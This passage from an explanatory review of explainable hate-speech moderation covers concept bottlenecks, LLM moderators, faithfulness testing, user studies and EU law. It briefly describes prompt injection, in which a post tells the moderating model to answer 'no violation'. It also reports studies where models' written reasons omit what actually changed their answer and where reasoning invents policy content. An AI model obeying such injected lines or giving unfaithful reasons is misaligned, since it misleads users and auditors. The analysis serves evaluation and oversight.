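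Another of their experiments raises doubts about whether the scores track the adjectives' meanings. When they added a definition of each adjective to the question, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.63 on the German tweets and 0.59 on the YouTube comments. Classification hardly changed on the tweets (0.781 to 0.778) and got worse on YouTube (0.739 to 0.702). If Llama's scores had already reflected the ordinary meaning of each adjective, adding a definition should have changed the scores less.

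An auditor can look for leakage in several ways.

1. Change something that the concept doesn't cover, such as the group in "Immigrants are disgusting", and see whether the concept's score moves. Differences that recur across many pairs of sentences are evidence of leakage.
2. Take posts that people gave the same label for the concept, and train a simple probe to predict something else from the concept's score, for example which group the post mentions. If it does much better than chance, the score carries that information.
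3. Replace the scores with people's yes-or-no judgments of the same concepts, and retrain the second step. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the model's decimals contained more than the concepts, although some of the loss will come from discarding honest differences of degree.
4. Replace the concepts with irrelevant ones, such as "wooden" and "Tuesday-like". If the classifier does nearly as well, its accuracy is no evidence that the original names mean anything.

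A long list makes leakage easier to miss because many slightly contaminated scores can together identify a topic or a group. In the adjective model, test performance stopped improving at about 100 randomly chosen adjectives. Shuffling any one adjective's scores among the posts barely affected the results, except for "insulting" on the German tweets, where F1 fell by 0.037. The plateau may be a sign of redundancy, as the researchers suggest. It also means that the decision would usually have been the same without any one adjective on a user's list.

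### Filling in the terms of a policy

Adjectives describe the tone of a post, while a moderation policy mostly concerns whom the post targets and what the writer does to them. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, took their concepts from a policy instead. They broke it down into *intents*, the kinds of abuse it prohibits, and *slots*, the parts a post must contain to count as a given kind, such as a target. They annotated 3,535 English posts this way and trained networks to predict the intent and find the words that fill each slot. The filled slots serve as the reason for the decision.

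For the running post, such a system might enter "immigrants" as the target and "disgusting" as the derogatory opinion. Highlighting would mark the same two words, but the slots also specify each word's supposed role, so a moderator can dispute the specific claim that "disgusting" is the writer's opinion. Whether the system could take that objection into account depends on how the engineers encoded the policy. If two filled slots are enough for a violation and there is no slot for the writer's stance, the system will remove every objection that repeats an insult, even though the list of slots it gives with each removal is accurate.

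### Language models that read the policy

A *language-model moderator* is a large language model that receives a written policy and a post and returns a decision, often with reasons.

1. Someone writes the policy, with a definition, a list of what violates it, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. Software puts the policy, the post and an instruction about the form of the answer into one prompt.
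3. The model writes its output one token at a time, with each token depending on the prompt and on everything it has written so far.
4. Software reads the label in the output and removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a person.

A classifier's stated reasons can influence its label only if it generates them before the label. Even then, it might have produced the same label without them.

These classifiers appeal to platforms mainly because a platform can change a rule by editing its text. An ordinary classifier usually has to be retrained for a new policy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. If the platform in the running example adds the exception "Leave up posts that object to such descriptions", the exception can protect the next post, provided the model applies it.

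In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models that write out their reasoning before giving a label, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3 percent on an internal test, the smaller one 43.6 percent, and the general model gpt-5-thinking 43.2 percent. The test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them, so these scores understate accuracy on individual policies. For example, if there were five policies and errors were independent, a model with about 86 percent accuracy on each would get roughly the larger model's score. On two public datasets, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 percent. None of these tests isolates hate speech, so they don't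 show how the models treat counter-speech.

OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models, and that running them on everything would take too much time and computing power. In its own similar system, the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content the language model examines. On a platform that worked this way, the written reason for a removal would not explain why the post was selected for examination. Hateful posts that the faster classifiers missed would get no reasoning.

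Putting the post in the same prompt as the instructions creates another weakness, because a user could add a line telling the model to answer "no violation". An ordinary classifier has no instructions for a post to override. OpenAI ran a related test in which a user's message tried to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger model resisted in 73 percent of cases and the smaller one in 51 percent, both worse than the models they came from. However, this was a chat test, and chat is not the models' intended use.

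CoPE is a much smaller model, with 9 billion weights. It accepts any written policy and returns a single token, 0 or 1, with no reasons. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025) trained it on what they call contradictory examples, in which the same post violates some policies and is permitted under others. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will get many of these wrong, so CoPE has to use the policy to label them correctly. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, which sells content labelling as a service, so independent tests would be stronger evidence than their own.

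On the CoPE developers' own hate-speech test, CoPE had an F1 of 91 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 87 percent. On Ethos, a public dataset, both had 84 percent. Of the Ethos comments that CoPE flagged, 20 percent were harmless according to the labels, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o missed more of the hateful comments. A platform might reasonably prefer either model, but the writer of a harmless post would be better off with GPT-4o.

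The internal figures also depend on how Chakrabarti and colleagues made the labels. They had another language model reword each policy, labelled the same posts under both versions with an automated tool built on GPT-4, and reviewed mainly the posts whose two labels differed. If the tool made the same mistake under both versions, it usually stayed in the data. They also avoided criteria that would require inferring an author's intentions, which makes the labels clear but leaves out much of what separates a reclaimed slur from an abusive one.

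*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a language model with lists of derogatory terms from Wiktionary (3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries). One part of the system searches the post for listed terms and uses the model to check whether each is derogatory in context. The other part uses the model to check directly whether the post attacks anyone because of their identity. The system flags the post if either part does, and when both do, the model merges their explanations into one. The model is instructed to treat quotations as non-hateful.

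With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the language model, F1 on English tweets was 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the direct question alone. The improvement came from finding more hate speech, with recall rising from 0.76 to 0.89. F1 rose from 0.91 to 0.93 in French and from 0.81 to 0.83 in Greek. A quarter of the flagged Greek tweets were not hateful according to the majority of annotators. The smaller open model gained nothing from the dictionary in English.

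When the test included only English tweets with unanimous labels, 97 percent of the system's flags were correct. That fell to 47 percent on a variant that seems to count a tweet as hateful only if all three annotators said it was. (The variant's written definition reads differently, but its recall is identical to that of the unanimous set, which fits this reading.) If that reading is right, annotators disagreed about roughly half of the English tweets the system flagged, and a moderator given a confidently worded explanation could easily miss that.

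Anyone can check part of the explanation by looking up the matched term in the dictionary. The dictionary would help little with the running example, because "disgusting" is not a slur against any particular group. Liartis and colleagues also worked from a United Nations definition of hate speech, and their list of protected characteristics includes occupation. "Accountants are disgusting" would count as hate speech under that list, though most platforms' rules would allow it.

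When the system was wrong, its explanations tended to include extra details to justify the flag. Raters sometimes complained that the explanations exaggerated how toxic the text was. A long, detailed explanation may therefore be a sign that the flag is wrong.

### Testing a written reason

Experiments on language models show that their written reasons often leave out what changed the answer. In the most recent evidence on hate speech, Wang and Song found that one model gave different verdicts and reasons for sentences that differed only in whether they named women or trans people. Neither reason mentioned that the group's name changed the verdict, which is clear only from comparing the two cases.

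In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Turpin and colleagues had found the same kind of omission in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was "(A)", models often switched to "(A)" on a new question and wrote an argument for it that did not mention the pattern. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and answering exam questions differs from applying a policy. Their method still transfers easily to classifiers. A tester changes one thing in the input, sees whether the answer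 changes, and checks whether the stated reason mentions what was changed.

To apply this to the running example, suppose a language-model moderator removes the post and writes, "The post describes immigrants, whom the policy protects, as disgusting." If this reason is complete, changing the group, the insult or the policy's list of protected groups should lead the moderator to keep the post, while rewording the objection should not affect the decision. The auditor runs each version 20 times because the output can vary. All results are invented.

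| Change | Expected from the reason | Removals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| none | removed | 19 |
| "immigrants" becomes "accountants" | left up | 1 |
| "disgusting" becomes "newcomers" | left up | 0 |
| reworded as "It is wrong to call immigrants disgusting" | removed | 2 |
| immigrants deleted from the policy's list of protected groups | left up | 18 |

The first two changes support the reason, and an auditor who made only those would accept it. The rewording shows that the reason is incomplete. The model can recognise an objection, but something about "You have to stop calling" prevents it from doing so here. The edited policy shows that part of the reason is false. The model removes the post whether or not the policy protects immigrants, so it is relying on some general idea of which groups deserve protection, and the reference to the policy doesn't explain the decision. An auditor can't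 run this last test on an ordinary classifier, because it has no policy to edit.

With an open model, the auditor can also edit the reasoning. To test whether the label depends on it, the auditor can add "The writer objects to this description" before the label and let the model continue. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that its influence on the answer varied greatly between tasks. An auditor would therefore have to measure this influence for moderation, and probably for each policy.

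OpenAI did not directly train gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to look good. This is sensible, because such training could teach a model to write what reviewers like to read. But OpenAI warns that, without this training, the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model received. A platform that copied the reasoning into a notice to the user might cite a rule it does not have.

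### Choosing between the designs

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues compared the two designs on the same data, which few studies have done. When they asked Llama 3.1 for the label directly, its macro-F1 averaged 0.42 over the five tasks. When the small trained network chose the label from Llama's adjective scores, the average was 0.69. GPT-4o averaged 0.66 when the prompt included five labelled examples. The bottleneck had an advantage because it learned from thousands of labelled examples, and some of the datasets use categories that a model could hardly guess from their names. Newer language models may well have overtaken it. The four that Wang and Song tested did well on HateCheck, but nobody seems to have run an adjective bottleneck on those sentences.

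A policy change is quickest to make with a language model, because editing the written policy takes minutes. A bottleneck can follow some changes without training. For example, an engineer can give "objects to what others say" a larger negative weight by hand, and a language model can score a newly added concept immediately. But a new distinction usually needs new labels for the second step. The effects of editing a written policy are harder to predict, however. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite work by Palla and others showing that small differences in a prompt's wording lead to inconsistent moderation decisions.

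That sensitivity is also the main reason a language model's answers can be unstable. Their method of labelling posts under two wordings of one policy could serve as a routine check. If the model removes the running post under one wording but keeps it under another that means the same, then neither the post nor the rule explains the removal. Trained classifiers can also be unstable, and Chakrabarti and colleagues cite findings by Gomez and others that equally accurate moderation models can disagree about individual posts because of choices as minor as the random seed used in training. The adjective scores were the same each time for a fixed prompt, and telling Llama to act as a linguist, a content moderator or one of several other experts changed them only slightly, with an average correlation of about 0.9.

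A bottleneck is easier to check than a language model's reason because anyone with the scores and weights can recompute the decision and see which concept was responsible. An auditor still has to test whether each score measures the concept it is named after. A language model's decision can't be recomputed from its reason, so the auditor has to run the model again on altered posts and policies. This requires the exact version that made the decision, which an outside company may no longer offer by the time someone complains. For a narrow rule that rarely changes, a short bottleneck that includes a concept for the writer's stance seems better. A platform with many changing rules will probably choose a language model, and should then keep the model version, the policy text and the full output for every removal.

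### Meta's plan and the Oversight Board's inquiry

The largest platforms are moving toward language models. In March 2026, Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies that supply human moderators. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the tools as built on large language models. Meta said that it would use them only once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and that its rules would stay the same. It was beginning to deploy them by the time of its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

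Meta's early published results include no figures for hate speech. The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams while making over 60 percent fewer mistakes. But scams have telltale signs, such as a false web address, so success in detecting them is weak evidence of how well the systems handle counter-speech.

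Meta says people will keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, but it doesn't mention appeals over a single removed post. A separate AI support assistant will make it easier for users to see why their content was removed. Meta doesn't say where the assistant gets its explanations. If it works only from the post and the published rules, its explanations may be plausible but not faithful.

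The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, responded within about a week. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and objected to letting language models that may not have human rights at their core decide what stays online. They asked for regular audits of actual performance and asked Meta to publish its test results across different cultures and conflict zones.

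On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened a wider inquiry with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It plans to write guidance for all companies that use language models to moderate content, drawing partly on early access to Meta's new system. It has asked the public how these models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how to prevent bias and invented output, and how users should learn about decisions and appeal them. It also wants recommendations for testing and auditing the systems.

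The Oversight Board describes its access as confidential, so outsiders may not be able to check its conclusions about Meta's system. It could reduce this problem by publishing its test sentences and the error rates for each kind of speech, with speech that objects to hate listed separately. It could also ask Meta to run altered versions of posts and policies, and report how often the written reasons predicted the result.

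## Whether explanations help moderators and users judge better

A moderator can read a faithful explanation of a classifier's score and still make the wrong decision. To find out whether explanations help, researchers measure how fast people decide, how often they are right, how many of the classifier's errors they catch, and whether they trust the classifier more when it is right than when it is wrong. For users, researchers also measure whether the process seems fair.

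A gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts, of which 80 are hateful and 20 are harmless, like the running post (all figures in this example are invented). Without explanations, moderators remove 68 of the hateful posts and keep 14 of the harmless ones, so they get 82 right. With explanations, they remove 76 and keep 8, so they get 84 right. Accuracy has risen, but the number of harmless posts removed has doubled from 6 to 12. A simple measure of well-placed trust reveals the problem:

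reliance gap = share of correct flags followed − share of wrong flags followed.

The gap falls from 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 to 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The explanations make moderators more likely to agree with the classifier, and that alone raises accuracy because most of its flags are correct.

### An experiment with professional moderators

Most experiments use members of the public, but Calabrese, Neves and colleagues recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat for *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024). Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the words that supposedly broke it. The tags use the scheme of intents and slots that Calabrese, Ross and Lapata derived from a policy. For example, the tags on "immigrants are parasites" mark "immigrants" as both the target and the protected characteristic,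 and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

The tags saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or about 22 minutes per thousand posts. This was 7.4 percent of the roughly 18 seconds they spent on each post. The rule descriptions made no measurable difference to speed, probably because the moderators already knew the rules. With the tags, nine moderators became significantly faster, three became slower, and thirteen did not clearly change. All three who slowed down had started with the tagged posts, so part of the delay may have come from getting used to unfamiliar material.

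Accuracy did not change significantly, even though the researchers had deliberately made a fifth of the explanations wrong. Half of these wrong explanations presented a harmless post as a violation. One such post reads "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The researchers deleted the tag that correctly marked "Shut up" as disagreement, so the explanation ignored the writer's stance, much as the classifier does with the running post.

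The moderators were not significantly worse at judging harmless posts with wrong tags than those with no tags. This is encouraging, but Calabrese and colleagues don't report separate results for posts that object to hate, and a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a small decline in performance. They also scored the moderators against labels from a public dataset, although platforms normally treat moderators' own decisions as the standard.

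People wrote the original tags because the best available model for producing them had an F1 of only 53 percent. A platform using that model's tags might save less time, or none. In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred having the tags, but some criticised the errors and said they still had to read the whole post for context.

### Highlighted words

Highlighting is the most common way to present attributions. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested it on 480 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read 48 Wikipedia comments and guessed what share of other readers had called each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the classifier got wrong, so it predicted the correct range for only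 37.5 percent of the comments in the study. The main results, in percent of answers, were as follows:

| Shown with the comment | Correct | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.75 |
| Classifier's prediction | 52.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4 | 33.7 | 13.9 | 9.95 |

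None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Showing people the prediction alone raised their agreement with the classifier from 43 to 53 percent, and they followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong. Adding highlights did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones, but they no longer needed extra time to consider the prediction.

When people saw highlights without a prediction, they overestimated toxicity less often and underestimated it more often, perhaps because they paid less attention to words that were not highlighted. They were also less inclined to question the classifier when it highlighted nothing. A moderator who sees highlights might therefore be slightly more likely to keep the running post, but also more likely to miss a coded insult that the classifier failed to detect.

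Faithful explanations gave no advantage in this experiment. In another version, a much simpler model chose the highlighted words from a fixed list, regardless of which words the main classifier had relied on. People did about as well with those highlights as with the main classifier's own.

Changing the layout doesn't seem to help either. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024), in *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*, asked 114 people to rate whether 20 sentences were racist or misogynistic, first without an explanation and then with one. A third saw each sentence with its words shaded by relevance, a third saw a list of the words most relevant across the training data, and a third saw both. No layout changed the ratings significantly.

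This evidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because the researchers chose a sample size suited to detecting large effects. For the shaded words, they estimated a change of −0.22 on their statistical model's scale, with a margin of error of about 1.24. Participants also rated each sentence again after committing to an answer, and several found the language so obviously offensive that an explanation had little to add. One complained that the highlighting was "strangely unfocused", and another noticed that it had missed a racist description of someone's lips. Such comments could help a developer find faults even if the highlights don't change anyone's decision.

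Explanations can also affect how moderators feel. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, had 283 paid participants review 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. Negative feelings rose by 1.70 points on average among people who saw highlights and by 3.42 among those who saw no explanation. A third group saw a counterfactual, a slightly altered tweet that the classifier would not have flagged. In that group, negative feelings rose by 4.11 points among Asian participants and 1.74 among others. These results need repeating, because the researchers compared many outcomes and these differences only just reached significance. But a platform that measured only speed would miss any such effects, and it might assign Asian moderators more of this work, because Asian participants were considerably faster than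 others when shown counterfactuals.

### Marking who is attacked and how

In one recent experiment, tags that also name the type of attack improved accuracy a good deal. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people through Clickworker, another site for paid tasks, to judge about 63 posts each. The tags came from a model trained on examples labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some tags named a group mentioned in the post, and others named an intent, such as derogation or threat.

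People were right 67 percent of the time without tags, 68 percent with group tags and 79 percent with intent tags. With intent tags on random words, they were right only 66 percent of the time, so drawing attention to part of the post did not help by itself. A classifier trained on text with the tags inserted showed a similar pattern on the same dataset. Its F1 was 72.9 percent without tags and 79.1 percent with intent tags, but only 61.1 percent with group tags.

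The tags may have helped only by giving people a useful second opinion, not by explaining anything. All the intents are kinds of hate, so a reader who sees a tag such as "derogation" also learns that another model classified the post as hateful. To check this, researchers could show another group that model's classification without marking any words. Carvallo and colleagues did show some participants the classifier's own confidence, and accuracy was 71 percent, but this classifier was right only 70 percent of the time. They also don't give separate results for harmless posts, and none of their tags marks an objection.

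The results on speed seem to contradict the Snapchat experiment. Intent tags increased the average time per post from 27 to 33 seconds, while similar tags made the professionals faster. This may be because professionals already know what to look for and tags help them find it, whereas the public has to work out what each tag means. Accurate tags written by people may also be quicker to use than a model's tags. No experiment has given the same tags to both kinds of reader, so these causes can't be separated.

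### Explanations written as sentences

A sentence can imply a stereotype that no single word in it expresses. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that name the targeted group and spell out the stereotype, or say why an offensive-looking post is harmless. The study assigned 454 Mechanical Turk workers to see no explanation, only the name of the targeted group, an explanation written by GPT-3.5, or one written by experts. Everyone judged the same 30 posts, 20 of which counted as hard because a toxicity classifier had got them wrong. The table gives the workers' accuracy in percent, with the no-explanation figures calculated from the gains that *BiasX* reports for expert explanations.

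| Posts | GPT-3.5 explanations that were correct | No explanation | GPT-3.5 explanation | Expert explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60.0 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 64.1 |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90.0 | 72.4 | 77.7 | 80.1 |
| All, including easy posts | 83.3 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 80.4 |

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's explanations improved accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 2.4 points, but their other figures imply a slight fall. The 2.4 is probably the average over both kinds of hard post, subtly toxic and harmless. The explanations helped on harmless posts, where they were usually right, but not on subtly toxic ones, where they were often wrong. For one toxic post that GPT-3.5 misclassified as harmless, 39.8 percent of workers judged it correctly with the explanation, compared with 55.4 percent without one.

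Every kind of explanation added 4 to 5 seconds per post, even when it only named the targeted group in one or two words. Those names did not improve accuracy. Of the workers who saw only the group's name, 56 percent found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41 percent of those who saw full explanations. The group tags in Carvallo and colleagues' experiment also barely improved accuracy. Most classifiers are already good at finding group names, but moderators seem to need help judging how a post treats the group.

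A fluent explanation can also make a false accusation convincing. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write two explanations for each of 100 tweets, one arguing that the tweet was hateful and one arguing that it was not, regardless of which was true. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States to judge the tweets and rate the explanations. One tweet told someone to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own posts. When prompted to explain why it was hateful, GPT-3 wrote that the tweet downplayed the severity of Nazi ideology.

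On hateful tweets, people found the true explanation much more persuasive than the false one (3.60 against 2.33 on a scale from 1 to 5), but on harmless tweets they found the false explanation more persuasive (3.37 against 3.03). People were therefore fairly good at rejecting false defences but poor at rejecting false accusations, and accepting a false accusation is the error that matters to the writer of the running post. The explanations could lead people to misjudge roughly 20 percent of the tweets. Different people judged the tweets with and without explanations, so ordinary disagreement between raters may account for some of that figure.

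Wang and colleagues found that showing the arguments for both labels side by side could reduce the risk. A newer experiment supports this in a related task, reporting illegal posts to a platform. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, gave 450 participants a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German criminal law. One group had no help. A second had a language-model assistant that recommended one legal provision and justified it. The third group's assistant gave arguments for and against several provisions without recommending any. In both assisted groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

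When the advice was wrong, participants who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single recommendation. When the advice was right, the single recommendation led to faster decisions. But the single recommendation did not improve the reasons participants wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse than those of people who had no help. The same could happen to a moderator who has to record why a post broke a rule.

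Outside moderation, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers to factual questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For a moderator, the closest equivalent to a source would be the policy clause, which may contain an exception that the explanation leaves out. Moderators who already know the clause might gain less from seeing it, as the Snapchat results suggest.

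### Users whose posts were removed

The best-known evidence on how removal explanations affect users comes from Reddit. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million posts and what users did after a removal. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, and moderators may have chosen to explain removals to people who seemed willing to learn.

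Fewer later removals are a good result if users have learned a reasonable rule. After a wrongful removal, though, they may mean that users have stopped posting things that should be allowed. If the writer of the post in our running example learns that "disgusting" caused the removal, she might stop objecting to people who use the word. Her later posts would stay up, and the explanation would look like a success in the platform's figures.

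Perceived fairness is harder to improve. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran an online experiment on whether different ways of appealing improved people's view of automated moderation. None of the designs made decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none gave people a greater sense of control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision, the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the purpose of moderating content. Explaining one score doesn't answer those wider objections. A higher fairness rating also wouldn't show that decisions had become more accurate, since people might just have found the notice polite or convincing.

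### Paid participants as stand-ins for moderators

Of the experiments on judging posts, only the one at Snapchat tested working moderators. Carvallo and colleagues recruited their participants through Clickworker, though they call these participants moderators and describe them as professionals in an appendix. Five senior moderators chose the posts. Paid participants are a reasonable substitute for ordinary users who report posts, but they are less suitable for predicting what happens in a moderation queue.

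Professional moderators know the policy and have seen thousands of violations, so they have less to learn from an explanation. They may also be harder to mislead. Wrong explanations did not significantly reduce moderators' accuracy at Snapchat, but they misled many of the paid participants in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. These results are only loosely comparable, because the Snapchat moderators saw tags and the paid participants read persuasive sentences.

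Paid participants also judged fewer posts than moderators do. Most judged between 12 and 63, too few to show whether moderators might stop checking explanations after reading them all day and finding most of them correct. Even the Snapchat experiment only partly recreated normal conditions, because the moderators knew that the researchers were timing them and nearly half said that the posts differed from those they usually handle.

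The classifier's error rate also affects the results. Carton and colleagues used a sample on which the classifier was wrong more often than right, and warned participants that it was not entirely reliable. Calabrese and colleagues simulated a classifier whose flags were right 90 percent of the time. A platform should not expect either result to transfer directly to a queue with a different error rate.

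### Choices for a moderation screen

The evidence favours showing the full text alongside short tags that identify the target and what the post supposedly does to them. In the running example, tags could mark "immigrants" as the target, "disgusting" as the insult and "stop calling" as a possible objection. The objection tag matters most here because the other two alone make the post look like an attack. If the platform's tagging model often misses objections, showing the post without tags is probably safer.

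The full rule can stay behind a link, since 20 of the 25 Snapchat moderators said they looked at the rule descriptions only when in doubt. A language model's paragraph arguing for removal should not appear by default. For doubtful posts, moderators could see the best argument on each side and have more time to read. Carton and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, asking for a first judgment before showing the prediction. This might reduce the prediction's influence but would lose some of the time saved.

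Before adopting any design, the platform should test it with its own moderators during normal shifts, including some posts whose correct labels it already knows. Some of these should be posts that object to hate, shown with wrong explanations. One group of moderators should see no explanations and another should see tags on random words, to check that any benefit comes from the tags' content. The platform should report errors on hateful and harmless posts separately, along with decision times and the moderators' wellbeing.

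## Writing the reasons the law requires

If the writer of the running post lives in the European Union, Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires the platform that removes it to send her a *statement of reasons*. She can ask for more information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Texas and Florida have also passed laws that require explanations, but American courts have not settled whether those laws are constitutional. None of these laws mentions attributions or concept vectors, so a platform must decide how much of what its engineers know about a score to include in the notice.

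### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 applies when a service that stores users' content removes a post, makes it less visible, stops payments for it, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement has to reach the user by the date of the restriction at the latest. It must give:

1. what the platform did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long;
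2. the facts and circumstances it relied on, including whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative;
3. any use of automated means, both in finding the content and in deciding what to do with it;
4. for content it considers illegal, the legal ground and why the content is illegal on that ground;
5. for content that it considers contrary to its terms, the clause and why the content conflicts with it;
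6. how the user can challenge the decision, for example through a complaint to the platform, an outside dispute body or a court.

The information must also be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible, so that the user can make effective use of those remedies.

Nothing on this list requires the platform to disclose a score, the features that produced it or a threshold. One sentence saying that an automated system found and removed the post would satisfy item 3. The natural reading is that the platform must give the user the facts, the rule and the connection between them.

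When a classifier acts alone, however, a notice may satisfy item 5 but not item 2. Item 5 requires a justification, meaning a reason why the post breaks the rule, while item 2 concerns faithfulness, meaning whether the notice reports what the platform relied on when it decided. A moderator who reads the post and applies the rule can usually meet both requirements with the same explanation. But if the classifier removes the post automatically, nobody has applied the rule to it. The classifier produced a score of 0.91, and software then attached the standard text for hateful conduct. That text may be a plausible justification, but it doesn't describe a decision that depended on a group name appearing with an insult. On a strict reading of item 2, a notice that misstates what the decision relied on breaches Article 17 even if the post does break the cited rule.

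### What data-protection law adds

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) argue in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion for a Dutch appeal, that this right covers a platform's assessments of a user's posts, including algorithmic results. If the platform stored the 0.91 score with the running post, the post's writer could probably obtain it.

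Stronger rights apply when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Unless a law sets its own safeguards, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

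It is doubtful that Article 22 of the GDPR covers the removal of a single post, because losing one remark may not affect its writer significantly. Losing an account that someone needs for work probably would. A moderator's review can also take a decision outside Article 22, but only if the review is more than a formality. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on it. A removal might therefore still count as an automated decision if the moderator almost always follows the classifier.

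The leading case on what the explanation must contain is C-203/22, Dun and Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have led to a different result.

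That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, and Selbst and Barocas's objection applies to it. The platform could report that the example post would have stayed up without "disgusting" or without "immigrants". The writer would learn more from being told that removing "stop" barely moves the score, which means her own objection did little to protect the post. A platform could leave this out and still appear to follow the court's suggestion by reporting only the changes that would have saved the post.

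*Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026) points out that the court left open what counts as "meaningful" information. In April 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority proposed an answer in draft guidelines, which Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, organisations should give everyone a general explanation of how they make such decisions, usually in advance. On request, they should add a specific explanation that includes the personal data used, the weight of each factor, and intermediate results such as scores. If the authority keeps this wording, and if Article 22 covers the removal, the writer could ask for the 0.91 score and the words that contributed most to it. But a list of weighted words can't show how the classifier treated the writer's stance, and the authority warns that such techniques may need additional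 information.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to explanation, but it does not appear to cover ordinary content moderation. It applies to decisions based on high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit and policing. Content moderation is not listed, and a classifier doesn't become high-risk under Annex III just because one of its decisions harms a user.

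### An account hidden by one word

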